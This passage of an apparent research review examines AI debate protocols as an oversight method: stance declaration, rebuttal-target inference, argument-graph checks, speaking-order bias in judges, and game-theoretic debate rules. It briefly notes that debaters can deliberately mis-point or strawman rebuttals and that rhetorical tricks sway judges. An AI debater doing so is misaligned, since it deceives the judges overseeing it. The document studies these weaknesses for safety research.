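The gains in alignment over ordinary debate are large. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, is +1.43 on MedQA and +1.62 on MedThink. A repeat on 100 MedThink questions with Llama 3.3 70B gave +1.99. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Ordinary debate made the agents contradict each other less but also made their reasoning less similar, which is the "consistency illusion" in the paper's title.

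Part of the gain on MedQA came before any debate. First-round answers under GDP were already more aligned than ordinary independent answers (*d* = +0.62), so the CLAIM and GROUND format has an effect by itself. The second round added 1.51, which Wang and Yang attribute to taking stances. But agents in that round also see each other's answers and follow the rule about changing their own. Seeing the answers is probably not enough, since agents in ordinary debate see them too and don't become more aligned. The experiment had no second GDP round without the STANCE field, so its results can't separate the effect of STANCE from that of the rule.

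Accuracy, however, was lower than with independent voting, by 2.4 points on each question set with Qwen and by 6 points with Llama. None of these drops is statistically significant, and Wang and Yang don't claim that GDP improves accuracy. Still, accuracy fell in all three comparisons, so these results don't support the idea that declaring stances leads agents to better answers.

### What the alignment score leaves open

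An agent that restates a colleague's claim in order to agree with it will reuse some of the same words, and this similarity raises the score. Wang and Yang attribute the effect of STANCE partly to shared vocabulary. When they removed the labels CLAIM, GROUND and STANCE from the text, the effect shrank by only 6–10%, so the labels are not the main cause. But the restated claims were still in the text. Better evidence comes from GPT-4o's ratings of the overall logic of agreeing pairs, which averaged 4.86 out of 5 for GDP and 4.50 for ordinary debate.

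Three medically trained annotators also rated 50 pairs of explanations. They agreed closely with each other, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.26 with the alignment score. One reason is that the explanations in every pair gave the same answer and scored fairly high, which left little variation to correlate. Even so, the score is a poor guide to whether two explanations fit together. Pairs with different final answers still scored between 0.83 and 0.95 because they used similar medical language, whereas GPT-4o gave them 2 or 3 out of 5.

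MedThink also includes reasoning steps written by clinical experts, and Wang and Yang measured what share of them at least one agent covered. The share was 88.8% for independent answers, 80.2% after ordinary debate and 85.6% under GDP. Stance-taking seems to reduce the number of steps lost in debate, but coverage was still lower than with no debate.

The bigger problem for judged debate is that the experiment has no judge and no opposing sides. CARA excludes pairs of debaters who defend different answers, and a judge has no reason to want their arguments to sound alike. GDP did make some contradictions easier to see, which is more relevant to judged debate. Among the 50 least aligned cases with a correct answer, the agents cited conflicting facts in 12 cases on MedQA and 15 on MedThink, against 2 and 1 in ordinary debate. Some of that increase is automatic, because GDP removed other kinds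 of misalignment and so left more of the 50 places for conflicting facts. In one case, two agents wrote that vascular resistance falls in shock from blood loss, when it actually rises, and then corrected themselves. A judge could ask about an error stated that plainly, but might miss it in vaguer prose.

### Declared and inferred targets

A designer can have a classifier or a language model read the finished transcript and link each rebuttal to its target, instead of asking debaters to name their targets. Debaters can then write as they like, but the links are often wrong.

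In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) gave models pairs of statements from student essays and asked whether the first supports the second, attacks it or has no relation to it. They report F1, which combines the share of predicted links that are right (precision) with the share of real links found (recall). Their best method reached an average F1 of 0.585 across the three labels, but only 0.427 on attacks. RoBERTa-base, a smaller model trained on labelled essays, scored 0.071 on attacks after seeing 160 examples of them. The test set had 42 attacks among 2,407 pairs, so the figures for attacks are rough.

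The best method had two models debate a pair's label only when a first model was unsure of it. Debating those 332 pairs corrected 84 labels and made 48 correct labels wrong. When the models debated every pair, they corrected 249 labels and made 236 correct ones wrong, often because one model argued plausibly against a correct label.

Inference works much better on easier material. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) reached F1 scores of 0.79 with ModernBERT, a fairly small classifier, and 0.81 with a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained for the task. Their texts were short, people had already divided them into statements, and half of the test pairs were unrelated. When ModernBERT labelled a pair as a rebuttal, it was right 89% of the time, but it found only 70% of the real rebuttals.

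Missing three links in ten is a serious problem for a status calculation. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all four attacks in a four-step chain is about 24%. Suppose the car conversation ends with Paul's reply that newspapers are unreliable, and the classifier misses the link between that reply and Olga's newspaper reports. The program then counts Olga's argument as unanswered and calculates that Paul is losing when he is ahead.

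Declared targets can go wrong too, and an error that a classifier makes by accident can be a deliberate move by a debater.

| Error | When the debater declares the target | When a model infers it |
|---|---|---|
| False pointer | The debater names a damaging argument but writes about something else | The model takes a shared topic for an attack |
| Weaker version | The debater names the right argument but answers an easier claim | The model notices a conflict and links the reply to the original claim |
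| Missing link | The debater answers two arguments and names only one | The model overlooks an indirect criticism |

If the program treats every unanswered attack as successful, a false pointer can leave a good argument defeated until the other side uses a turn to reply. GDP doesn't prevent such pointers. In Wang and Yang's worked example, about a patient with high blood sugar, agent A writes that it disagrees with agent B about insulin, but B's answer recommends metformin. B may have suggested insulin in the first round, which the example leaves out, or A may be disputing something B never claimed.

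Requiring debaters to quote the claim they are rebutting makes it harder for them to answer a weaker version of it. The debate prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) requires the speaker to copy the opponent's exact claim, then choose whether to criticise its evidence or principle or to offer stronger evidence or a better principle. A program can check that the opponent wrote the quoted words, and the judge can compare the claim with the reply. However, a debater can still quote a side remark and ignore the main point.

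The two methods can also be combined. In a debate with 20 arguments, a classifier would have to read 380 ordered pairs, but if agents declare one target per argument, there are at most 19 links to check. A second model could read only those links and report any reply that doesn't address its target. It would still miss attacks that nobody declared, but it wouldn't have to find a few real links among hundreds of unrelated pairs.

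### Ranking arguments by their attacks

Once a debate has links, a program can also produce a ranking instead of labelling each argument in or out. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, do this with scores that fall when an argument has strong attackers and rise when other arguments attack those attackers. With the settings from their main experiments, the scores settle at values that satisfy

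$$s_j=\frac{1+0.6\sum_k D_{kj}\,s_k}{1+\sum_i W_{ij}\,s_i}$$

Here $s_j$ is the strength of argument $j$, and $W_{ij}$ measures how strongly argument $i$ attacks argument $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The defence term $D_{kj}$ comes from two-step paths, in which argument $k$ attacks an argument that attacks $j$.

The car conversation shows how this differs from Prakken's rule. The scores here leave out Olga's question and count each declared attack at full strength. Paul's reply about newspapers has no attackers, so it scores 1. Olga's newspaper argument has one attacker and scores 0.5. Paul's airbag argument has one weakened attacker and one defender, so it scores 1.6/1.5, or about 1.07. That is a little odd, because it is higher than the score of an argument that nobody has attacked. When Olga adds the maximum speed, the airbag argument drops to 1.6/2.5 = 0.64, whereas Prakken's rule marks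 it as out.

Misra and colleagues tested the method on STRUCTDEBATE, a collection of 7,000 machine-written arguments on 50 motions. Most come from 250 debates in which one model argued both sides over ten turns, and the rest come from pools of arguments written independently. Six judge models each scored how strongly every argument attacked every other, and the formula turned each judge's scores into a ranking. These rankings agreed with each other much more than the rankings the judges made directly. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, rose from 0.31 to 0.63 in the debates and from 0.34 to 0.62 in the pools. Explaining the criterion to the judges without using the formula raised tau slightly in the pools, to 0.39, but lowered it to 0.06 in the debates.

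In a debate about police searches, GRASP ranked one argument for requiring warrants first for five judges and second for the sixth. In the direct rankings, the same argument ranged from 5th to 20th.

Judges can agree and still be wrong, though. Misra and colleagues state that the scores measure neither truth nor persuasiveness, and they found no meaningful relationship with human ratings of how convincing an argument is. A false claim does well if nobody attacks it, as it does under Prakken's rule. We also can't learn much about declared targets from these results, because the judge models inferred the attacks by scoring every pair. The formula works with any set of links, so a designer could use declared ones, but a false link would then affect the scores of several arguments.

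### Checking the graph

Structural errors in a graph are easier to handle than errors of meaning. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) added one defect at a time to 112 human-annotated argument graphs. The defects included missing fields, duplicate identifiers, references to records that don't exist, and loops in the support links. They then compared an ordinary program and a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, as reviewers of the graphs.

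The model detected 96% to 100% of the defects, depending on the type, but it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs as defective. On 6.2% of the correct graphs, its verdict varied across three identical requests. It typically took 2.8 seconds per check, while the program took about a millisecond. The program made no errors on these defects because its rules define them. The graphs had at most ten nodes, so the model's detection rate might be lower on a long debate.

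False objections create needless work if debaters have to rewrite their records after each one. The reviewer objected to 13.8% of graphs that contained exceptions, which are similar to undercutting attacks, and 5.6% of the rest, because it sometimes mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. Bąba and Chudziak recommend first running exact checks and calculating whether the main claim survives its attacks. A language model would then review only what is left, such as whether the graph matches the text, and uncertain cases would go to debate or human judgement. They tested only the exact checks and the reviewer, so the benefit of the full sequence is still a prediction.

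In another test, a model had to fill in extra fields for the same graphs. It never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list of values. One field accepted any text and only suggested a standard classification, and the model used invalid labels for it in 24 of the 112 graphs. A debate protocol should therefore give debaters a fixed list of reply types and reject anything else, instead of only describing the options in the prompt.

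### When a parsing failure looks like a change of mind

All these systems need a program to extract answers or fields from a model's text. When extraction fails, the program still has to record something, and the recorded value can look like an effect of the debate.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judge models decide which of two responses was better and then argue for up to three rounds. The largest gain in accuracy between the first round and the final decision was 31.7 percentage points, when the small Qwen3-1.7B argued with the much stronger GLM-5.1. The weak judge may have learned from the strong one, but Yang and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain came from debate. Their program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict and kept the previous verdict after a later failure, and it saved neither the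 raw responses nor a note of which ones had failed.

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, but the program can't read 40% of its first-round replies and records them as "A". If "A" is correct half the time, the recorded accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. If the program can read every reply in the next round, recorded accuracy rises to 80% even though the judge hasn't changed any of its answers. The rule for later rounds can hide a failure in the opposite way, because it records an unreadable reply as if the judge had read the rebuttal and kept its answer.

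Structured records add fields that can fail, so a comparison between debates with and without declared targets would need to save every raw response and report each format's failure rate. Otherwise, one format could win because its output is easier to read.

The GDP results may contain an example. After ordinary debate, 76 of the 500 MedQA questions had no majority answer, compared with 2 before the agents saw each other's answers. If those 76 counted as wrong, the reported accuracy of 84.2% would require 421 of the other 424 answers to be right, which is implausible given that independent voting scored 83.8%. The accuracy calculation probably treats these questions differently from the alignment calculation, perhaps because it included answers that the alignment calculation could not parse. The second-round prompt for ordinary debate also ends with a request for an answer in a fixed format,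 without repeating the request for reasoning. An agent that replied with just a letter would have followed that last instruction, but Wang and Yang's analysis would count the reply as "reasoning collapse".

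## Who should speak when, and does the order change the verdict?

A debater can only answer arguments it has already read, so the order of turns determines which arguments each side can rebut. Order can also affect the judge directly, because people and language models may give extra weight to what they read first or last.

### Four ways to order the turns

In the diagrams below, A1 is debater A's turn in round 1, and an arrow means that whoever comes next has read everything before it.

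With simultaneous turns, the program holds back what each debater writes until both are finished, and then shows both turns to everyone.

> A1 and B1 together → A2 and B2 together → A3 and B3 together → verdict

When debaters write simultaneously, both have the same information, and the program can run the two models in parallel. But replies come a round late. If Alice raises the passport problem with Bali while Bob is writing that Alaska is cold, neither can answer the other's objection until the next round. Anything new in the final round goes unanswered, so each side still gets a last word.

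With alternating turns, also called sequential turns, each debater reads the other's latest turn before writing.

> A1 → B1 → A2 → B2 → A3 → B3 → verdict

Disputes develop faster when the debaters speak in turn than when they speak simultaneously. Bob's "Bali", Alice's passport objection and Bob's reply about expedited service fit into two rounds instead of three. But the second speaker gets more chances to reply. Over three rounds, the second speaker can answer all three of the first speaker's turns, while the first can answer only two of the second's.

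Round-robin order extends alternating turns to three or more agents.

> A1 → B1 → C1 → A2 → B2 → C2 → vote or verdict

Only A gives its first answer independently. B has read one answer before giving its own, and C has read two. Later agents can correct an earlier mistake, but they can also copy it.

The shortest option is for each debater to write an opening without seeing the opponent's, after which the judge decides.

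> A1 and B1 together → verdict

Each debater has to guess what the other will say and rebut it in advance. This takes little compute and treats both sides equally, but a false claim that the opponent didn't expect goes unchallenged.

### Anthropic's openings-only debates

Anthropic tried debates with only opening arguments in 2023 because, according to the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents and weren't coherent enough for several rounds. The new debaters, based on Claude 2, each wrote one argument for an assigned answer to a QuALITY question and tried to rebut the most obvious objections. The update points out that a debate with alternating turns is a game of perfect information, like chess, because each player sees every earlier move, while debaters who write at the same time have to plan against a move they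 can't see.

The experimenters rewarded each debater according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer, and trained the judge to pick the correct answer. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%. Opening statements can therefore help a judge even when nobody replies to them, at least if the debaters can quote from a story the judge can't see.

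Newer models can keep up a longer exchange, as in the three-round debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2026. The argument for using only opening speeches now depends more on cost, since the extra speeches in Elasky and colleagues' debates hardly changed the judges' verdicts.

### Do judges favour the first or the last speaker?

Two experiments with alternating turns had conflicting results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared simultaneous and alternating debates on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. Four models debated in every pairing, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. In the alternating debates, the judge significantly favoured the debater who spoke second. That debater has one more chance to attack and makes a closing statement that the opponent cannot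 answer.

Some of the difference between simultaneous and alternating debates could come from which model defended which position rather than from the speaking order. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both positions, while in the alternating ones, one model chose its position and the other had to take the opposite. The questions also have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage makes verdicts less accurate.

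In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters alternated for six turns, in which each described the case, then made its accusation, then rebutted the other's. The experiment mainly tested whether rhetorical tricks such as jargon and fallacies sway judges. These tricks did sway them, by 8.6 percentage points on average.

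Accuracy also differed by speaking order. Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, but only 41% when that debater spoke second. In debates without tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%. If the groups were about equal in size, judges sided with the first speaker in roughly 60% of all debates and 70% of those without tricks, even though the second speaker had the last word. Overall accuracy was only slightly better than chance, so something other than the evidence could have had a large effect on the verdicts.

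However, Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the same speaking order within each. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the innocent suspects in the second pair looked guiltier, the same gap would appear even if order had no effect. Running every story in both orders would have separated the two explanations.

If both results are real, the difference may come from what the judge knows at the start. Liu's judges had not read the story, so they first learned what had happened from the opening speaker. A judge of a moral dilemma already knows the situation and may be more impressed by the final rebuttal. One study also used human judges, while the other used a language model. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so this explanation is a guess.

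Even when debaters take turns simultaneously, order can still affect the verdict, because the judge reads one argument before the other. In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues had AI judges read each debate in both orders. The small open-source judges strongly favoured the argument they read first, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

It would be convenient if only weak judges had this bias, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found something different. Two copies of GPT-4o debated whether claims about Covid or climate change were true, over three rounds. When GPT-4o was the judge, its accuracy depended more on whether the correct debater spoke first than it did for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model and one of the open-source judges in Carro's experiment. A designer therefore can't predict the bias from the judge's size and has to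 measure it on the task in question. (Rahman and colleagues describe the debaters as arguing simultaneously but also as taking strict turns, so it isn't clear whether this is an effect of reading order alone.)

### How the first speaker steers a group

Consensus debates give clearer evidence, and it mostly favours the first speaker. *When Order Matters* tests groups of one strong model and two copies of a weaker one, with the strong model speaking either before both weak ones or after both. The models speak in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round wins. The test covers ten pairings of models on 798 multiple-choice questions.

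Each model also answered without any debate. The measure of influence covers only the questions on which the strong and weak models had disagreed and the group adopted one of their two answers. The group adopted the strong model's answer in 79.8% of these cases when the strong model spoke first, and in 58.8% when it spoke last.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Groups answered 68.8% of the questions correctly when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. The strong models alone scored 62.3%, so the weak models contributed something useful. When the strong model spoke last, prompting it to be less agreeable raised its influence to 68.4% and the group's accuracy to 68.1%. Prompting the weak models to be more agreeable as well raised the strong model's influence to 71.4% but lowered accuracy to 67.2%, perhaps because the weak models then contributed less.

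Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, help explain why the first speaker has so much influence. They took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash choose one of five verdicts, such as "not at fault" or "everyone is at fault". The models debated either simultaneously or in round-robin order until they agreed or reached four rounds.

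When GPT-4.1 and Claude wrote simultaneously, they agreed in the first round on 66.1% of the disputes. First-round agreement rose to nearly 90% when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 could read its verdict, but fell to about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude could read its verdict.

GPT-4.1 wasn't simply easy to persuade. In simultaneous debates, it changed its first verdict in 3.1% of disputes against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while those opponents changed theirs in 28.2% and 41.2%. It almost never gave up a verdict once it had stated one, but it readily adopted another model's verdict if it hadn't yet committed to its own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated the size of both tendencies with a statistical model:

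| Model | Factor by which its own previous verdict raises the odds of choosing it again | Factor for each agent that has already chosen a verdict in the current round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The effect of speaking order therefore depends on which model speaks when. In debates among all three, more than 70% of the disputes ended in "not at fault" when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. We can't say which order was better, since these disputes have no correct verdicts. The models are now old, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that newer reasoning models may behave differently.

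The first speaker's mistake can spread to the other agents. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three agents decide whether articles of the Japanese Civil Code support a given statement. One article lets a party waive the benefit of a deadline, but the waiver may not harm the other party. The statement was that a party cannot waive the benefit when doing so causes harm. The first agent said that the article supports this, and the other two immediately agreed. The correct answer was no, because the article limits the waiver's effect but doesn't forbid the waiver. A correct reading can spread just as quickly. In another case, the first agent noticed an exception that a single model had missed in all three attempts, and the others followed.

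Nguyen and colleagues compared ways of reaching a decision rather than speaking orders. With Qwen3-8B, voting after the discussion gave 89.4% accuracy and requiring consensus gave 87.2%. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, voting gave 84.8% and consensus 88.5%. They suggest that smaller models tend to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning too easily, while larger ones use the discussion to find errors. Llama 3.1 8B did best without debate, scoring 71.9% alone, 68.5% with voting and 64.5% with consensus.

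The advantage of speaking first may fade in some debates. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. Early on, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had started. In *When Order Matters*, by contrast, the first speaker's advantage was still large after four rounds.

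### Correcting for the order

The simplest correction is to show the judge the same debate twice, swapping the two sides' positions, and average the results. Let $m$ be how strongly the arguments favour debater A, and $b$ the judge's preference for whatever it reads first. If both are measured in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the preference is equally strong in both orders, then

$$\frac{(m+b)+(m-b)}{2}=m$$

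For example, suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance of being right after reading A first, but only 40% after reading B first. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, which average 0.49, or a probability of 62%. If the judge responds only to the order, the average is 50%, so swapping at least reveals that the judge has learned nothing from the debate. Swapping takes more people when the judges are human, because someone who has read the debate once will remember it the second time.

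Swapping the order of the two turns in a round works for simultaneous debates, since neither turn depends on the other. In an alternating debate, B's second turn may answer A's, and putting it first would make the exchange incoherent. The designer has to run the debate again with the other side opening instead. This takes more compute and adds a second source of variation, because the debaters may find better or worse arguments the second time.

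Choosing the speaking order at random takes no extra computation, and over many debates neither side gets the better position more often. This is enough for estimating average accuracy, but it doesn't help a user who needs one reliable verdict, because that verdict is still biased. In training, random order also sometimes rewards a debater for drawing the better position.

A designer who can't run every debate twice can test the effect of speaking order on a sample. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), which uses debate to detect fake news, changed the order on 100 real and 100 fake items and compared the scores. It counted a difference of up to 5 points on a 35-point scale as strong consistency.

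Swapping the speaking order becomes impractical for larger groups, since three agents have six possible orders and five have 120. Having every agent write its first answer independently before the round-robin starts would take less compute. GPT-4.1's behaviour suggests that this would stop some agents from copying the first answer, but it might also make them stick to their own mistakes.

One side sometimes has a good claim to the last word. In many courts, the side with the burden of proof speaks first and last in closing arguments, because it loses if it fails to persuade. The same reasoning applies when one AI proposes code and another criticises it, if the user shouldn't run the code until someone has shown it to be safe. The proposer then has the burden of proof and can reasonably reply last, as it does in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. When two answers compete and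 neither is the default, neither side has a special claim to the last word.

The final speaker could still introduce a false claim that nobody can challenge. Liu and colleagues told their debaters not to introduce new evidence in the rebuttals. With argument records, a program could enforce part of this rule by rejecting any closing record whose evidence isn't already in the debate, though new claims in ordinary prose would be harder to catch.

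### Questions from the judge

The judge can also have a turn. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, once both debaters had spoken, the judge could question either of them, point out a problem or ask for clarification. With three rounds, the debaters have two chances to respond to the judge before the verdict.

The judge can use questions to show the debaters what it hasn't understood, or to make a debater address an argument they have been avoiding. Questions are especially useful with simultaneous turns, when each side may raise an objection that the other doesn't answer. The judge can pick one of these objections and ask both sides about it. Each then answers without seeing the other's reply, which makes the answers easier to compare. In an alternating debate, the judge could use a question to let the first speaker answer the second speaker's closing argument, but only if the protocol allows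 an extra turn.

Questions also reveal what the judge is thinking, which a debater can use to tailor its case. They make experiments harder to control, because two judges who ask different questions end up with different debates. Researchers then can't show both judges the same transcript or make a clean comparison by swapping the sides.

There is little evidence that letting judges ask questions improves their verdicts. Khan and colleagues, who provide the more direct evidence, found no improvement. In Rahman and colleagues' study, human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy, but judges could ask questions in both formats, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the questions.

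## What can a judge infer when only a few arguments are allowed?

A judge who hears only a few arguments can also learn from what the debaters leave out. If Bob has one chance to answer Alice and gives a weak reply, the judge may suspect that he had no better one. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) worked out how much a judge can gain from such inferences in a game small enough to solve by counting.

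### Five facts, two arguments

Alice and Bob argue in front of a listener, who must side with one of them. Five facts bear on the decision. Each is equally likely to favour Alice or Bob, independently of the others, so there are $2^5 = 32$ equally likely states. The listener wants to side with whoever has at least three facts but doesn't know any of them. Alice and Bob know all five, and each only wants to win. A debater can prove that a fact favours them, but can't lie or present a fact that favours the other side.

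Glazer and Rubinstein allow two arguments in total, and every error in the game comes from that limit. If three were allowed, the listener could always decide correctly by asking Alice for three facts and siding with her only if she produced them.

The designer decides who presents the two arguments and sets a persuasion rule, which fixes the verdict for everything the listener might hear. Both debaters know the rule. A mistake is a state in which the wrong debater wins. If each debater presents one argument, counting the arguments on each side doesn't help, because in 30 of the 32 states both debaters have at least one fact to present.

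### One speaker, both at once, or in turn

Suppose first that only Alice speaks, and that she presents two facts. If any two facts persuade the listener, she wrongly wins in all ten states where she has exactly two. The best rule divides the five facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires both of the facts she presents to come from the same group. If she has three or more facts, at least two of them share a group, so she always wins when she should. She wrongly wins in only four states, those where she has just 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

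Every rule for a single speaker leads to at least four mistakes. Each pair of facts that the listener accepts causes one mistake, in the state where Alice has only those two facts. There are ten states where she has exactly three facts and should win, and each accepted pair lets her win in three of them. Three pairs cover at most nine of the ten, so the total is at least 3 + 1 = 4 mistakes. Four or more pairs cause at least four mistakes by themselves, and with fewer than three pairs she loses in at least four of the ten states.

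Both debaters can also present one fact each at the same time. Glazer and Rubinstein arrange the facts in a circle, with 5 next to 1, and Bob wins if his fact is next to Alice's. If Alice has three facts in a row, she wins by presenting the middle one. But in ten states each debater has to guess what the other will present, and the wrong debater wins half the time, which makes five mistakes on average.

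Glazer and Rubinstein give five mistakes as the minimum for simultaneous debate, but their proof contains a counting slip, and a lopsided rule does slightly better. Suppose Bob wins if Alice raises argument 1 and he raises 4 or 5, if she raises 2 and he raises 1 or 5, if she raises 3 and he raises 2 or 5, if she raises 4 and he raises 3, or if she raises 5, whatever he raises. The wrong debater then always wins in two states (when only 3 and 4 favor Alice, or only 1, 2 and 3 do) and wins half the time in five others, for an average of 4.5 mistakes. A corrected count shows that this is the minimum. The ranking of the formats doesn't change, since a single speaker still does better, with four mistakes.

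The best format is sequential. Alice presents a fact, and Bob answers with one of his. This is one of the optimal rules:

| Alice presents | Bob wins if he answers with | So Alice is safe if she has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

The last column gives the mistakes. Alice wrongly wins if she has only 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4. She wrongly loses if she has only 1, 3 and 5, because Bob can answer 1 with 2, and 3 or 5 with 4. She wins in the other nine states where she has exactly three facts. The three mistakes make up about 9% of the states.

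A similar count shows that no sequential rule makes fewer than three mistakes. Alice has five possible openings, so the last column can hold at most five sets. A set of one fact causes five mistakes. A pair causes one mistake and covers three of the ten states in which she has exactly three facts, while a triple causes none and covers only one. Two pairs and three triples cover at most 6 + 3 = 9 of the ten states, so there are at least three mistakes, two from the pairs and one from the uncovered state. With one pair the minimum is four, with no pairs it is five, and three or more pairs cause at least three by themselves.

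### What the missing reply reveals

The sequential format does better because the listener can learn about facts that nobody presents. If Alice presents fact 2 and Bob doesn't answer with fact 3 or 5, the listener can conclude that 3 and 5 also favour Alice. The listener then knows three facts, although Alice has proved only one. A single speaker with two arguments can't convey this much, because there is no opponent whose silence the listener can learn from.

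The force of a reply therefore depends on which argument it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that under every optimal rule, there is at least one pair of facts where the winning fact depends on which debater presents it. In the table, Bob can't beat 1 with 3, or 3 with 1. Blanchenay (2010) points out in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* that 4 and 5 do the opposite, since Bob can beat either with the other. All five facts are equally informative about the right verdict, so the differences come entirely from what Bob would have said if he could.

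In a longer debate, the same reply might refute one open argument and concede another, so to draw the right conclusion, the judge needs to know which argument it is meant to rebut.

People seem to have similar intuitions about which reply to choose. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent proves that it has got worse in Bangkok. The student can prove that it has improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but has time for only one of them. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. In another group of 62 students, whose opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% chose Brussels.

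The students may have assumed that neighbouring cities have similar schools, so another question was meant to rule this out. In it, two friends disagree about which of two television channels is better, and an expert has written a report for each weekday. The opponent cites Tuesday's report, and the student can reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% of 58 students preferred Wednesday's. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein report a similar result for a dispute about a band. After someone praises the musician on the far left, 66% would criticise the musician next to him rather than the one fourth from the left.

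Glazer and Rubinstein's explanation is that a distant reply sounds like an admission. A debater who answers a point about Tuesday with one about Thursday seems to concede that Wednesday also favors the other side. But these were small surveys of students at one university, who said which reply they would choose, not which would change a listener's mind.

The optimal rule also differs from the students' preference for nearby replies, and it would be hard to explain. Suppose the rule can only distinguish cities in the Far East from the rest. The best sequential rule then requires Bob to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region. It leads to seven mistakes. The earlier grouping rule, under which a single speaker has to name two cities from the same group, leads to only four. So the advantage of a reply can disappear if the listener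 needs a simple rule.

### List three claims, refute one

Glazer and Rubinstein mention a variant in which the judge makes no mistakes. Alice lists three facts that she says are in her favour, without proving any of them. Bob wins if he proves that one of the three favours him, and otherwise Alice wins. If at least three facts favour Alice, she can make a list that Bob can't refute. If only two or fewer do, any list she makes contains at least one false claim, and Bob knows which.

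The listener has to check only one fact, fewer than in any of the other formats, because this format separates claims from proof. Hearing Alice's list takes little effort, and Bob directs the listener's limited attention to the one item that can change the verdict.

In an argument record, the three claims would be joint premises of one argument, so Bob's rebuttal target has to specify both the record and the claim. Protocols that narrow a dispute to one claim over several rounds rely on the same principle, that a false case contains a specific false claim an opponent can single out.

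The benefit grows with the number of facts. Chevaleyre and Maudet extended the one-speaker version to larger games in *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*. With 21 facts and room for three proofs, they tried rules that divide the facts into groups and require all three proofs to come from one group. The best rule, with seven groups of three, gave the wrong verdict in 21% of states. With the list, Alice would name 11 facts, Bob would refute one, and there would be no errors. The listener would hear more claims but have to check only one.

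Another variant without errors lets Alice concede a fact. The facts again form a circle. If she claims a fact, Bob has to show that one of the next two favours him. If she concedes one, he has to show that the fact just before it or one of the next two also favours him. A debater favoured by exactly three facts always has a winning move, which is sometimes a concession. If facts 1, 3 and 4 favour Alice, for example, she can concede 2 and challenge Bob to show that 1, 3 or 4 favours him. Conceding a fact can help an honest debater if the listener then knows where to look for the rest of the evidence.

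Both variants require a clear standard, set in advance, for what would settle the question, such as "any three of these five facts." Most real disputes don't have one, and a debater who has lost on three points may argue that a fourth matters more.

### If debaters can lie

The list allows Alice to make a false claim, but Bob's refutation still has to be true. In debates between language models, a verified quotation or a test that makes a program fail comes close to this kind of proof. If Bob offers only an assertion, he can answer a true claim with a false one, leaving the listener with two contradictory statements.

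In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a single speaker who can claim anything and a listener who can check one fact. In one example, the listener should accept the speaker's request if at least two of three facts favour the speaker. The listener does best by asking the speaker to name two favourable facts and checking one of them at random. A speaker who has only one must also name a false one, which the listener catches half the time. Three of the eight possible combinations of facts have exactly one favourable fact, so the listener makes an average of 1.5 mistakes across the eight. If the speaker can predict which fact the listener will check, the listener makes at least two.

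Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, shows more generally that letting the listener ask questions can improve on a one-shot presentation of evidence only if the questions are unpredictable. A question the speaker can foresee adds nothing, because the speaker could have answered it at the start. This suggests that a judge who questions AI debaters should vary the questions, at least when there isn't time to check everything.

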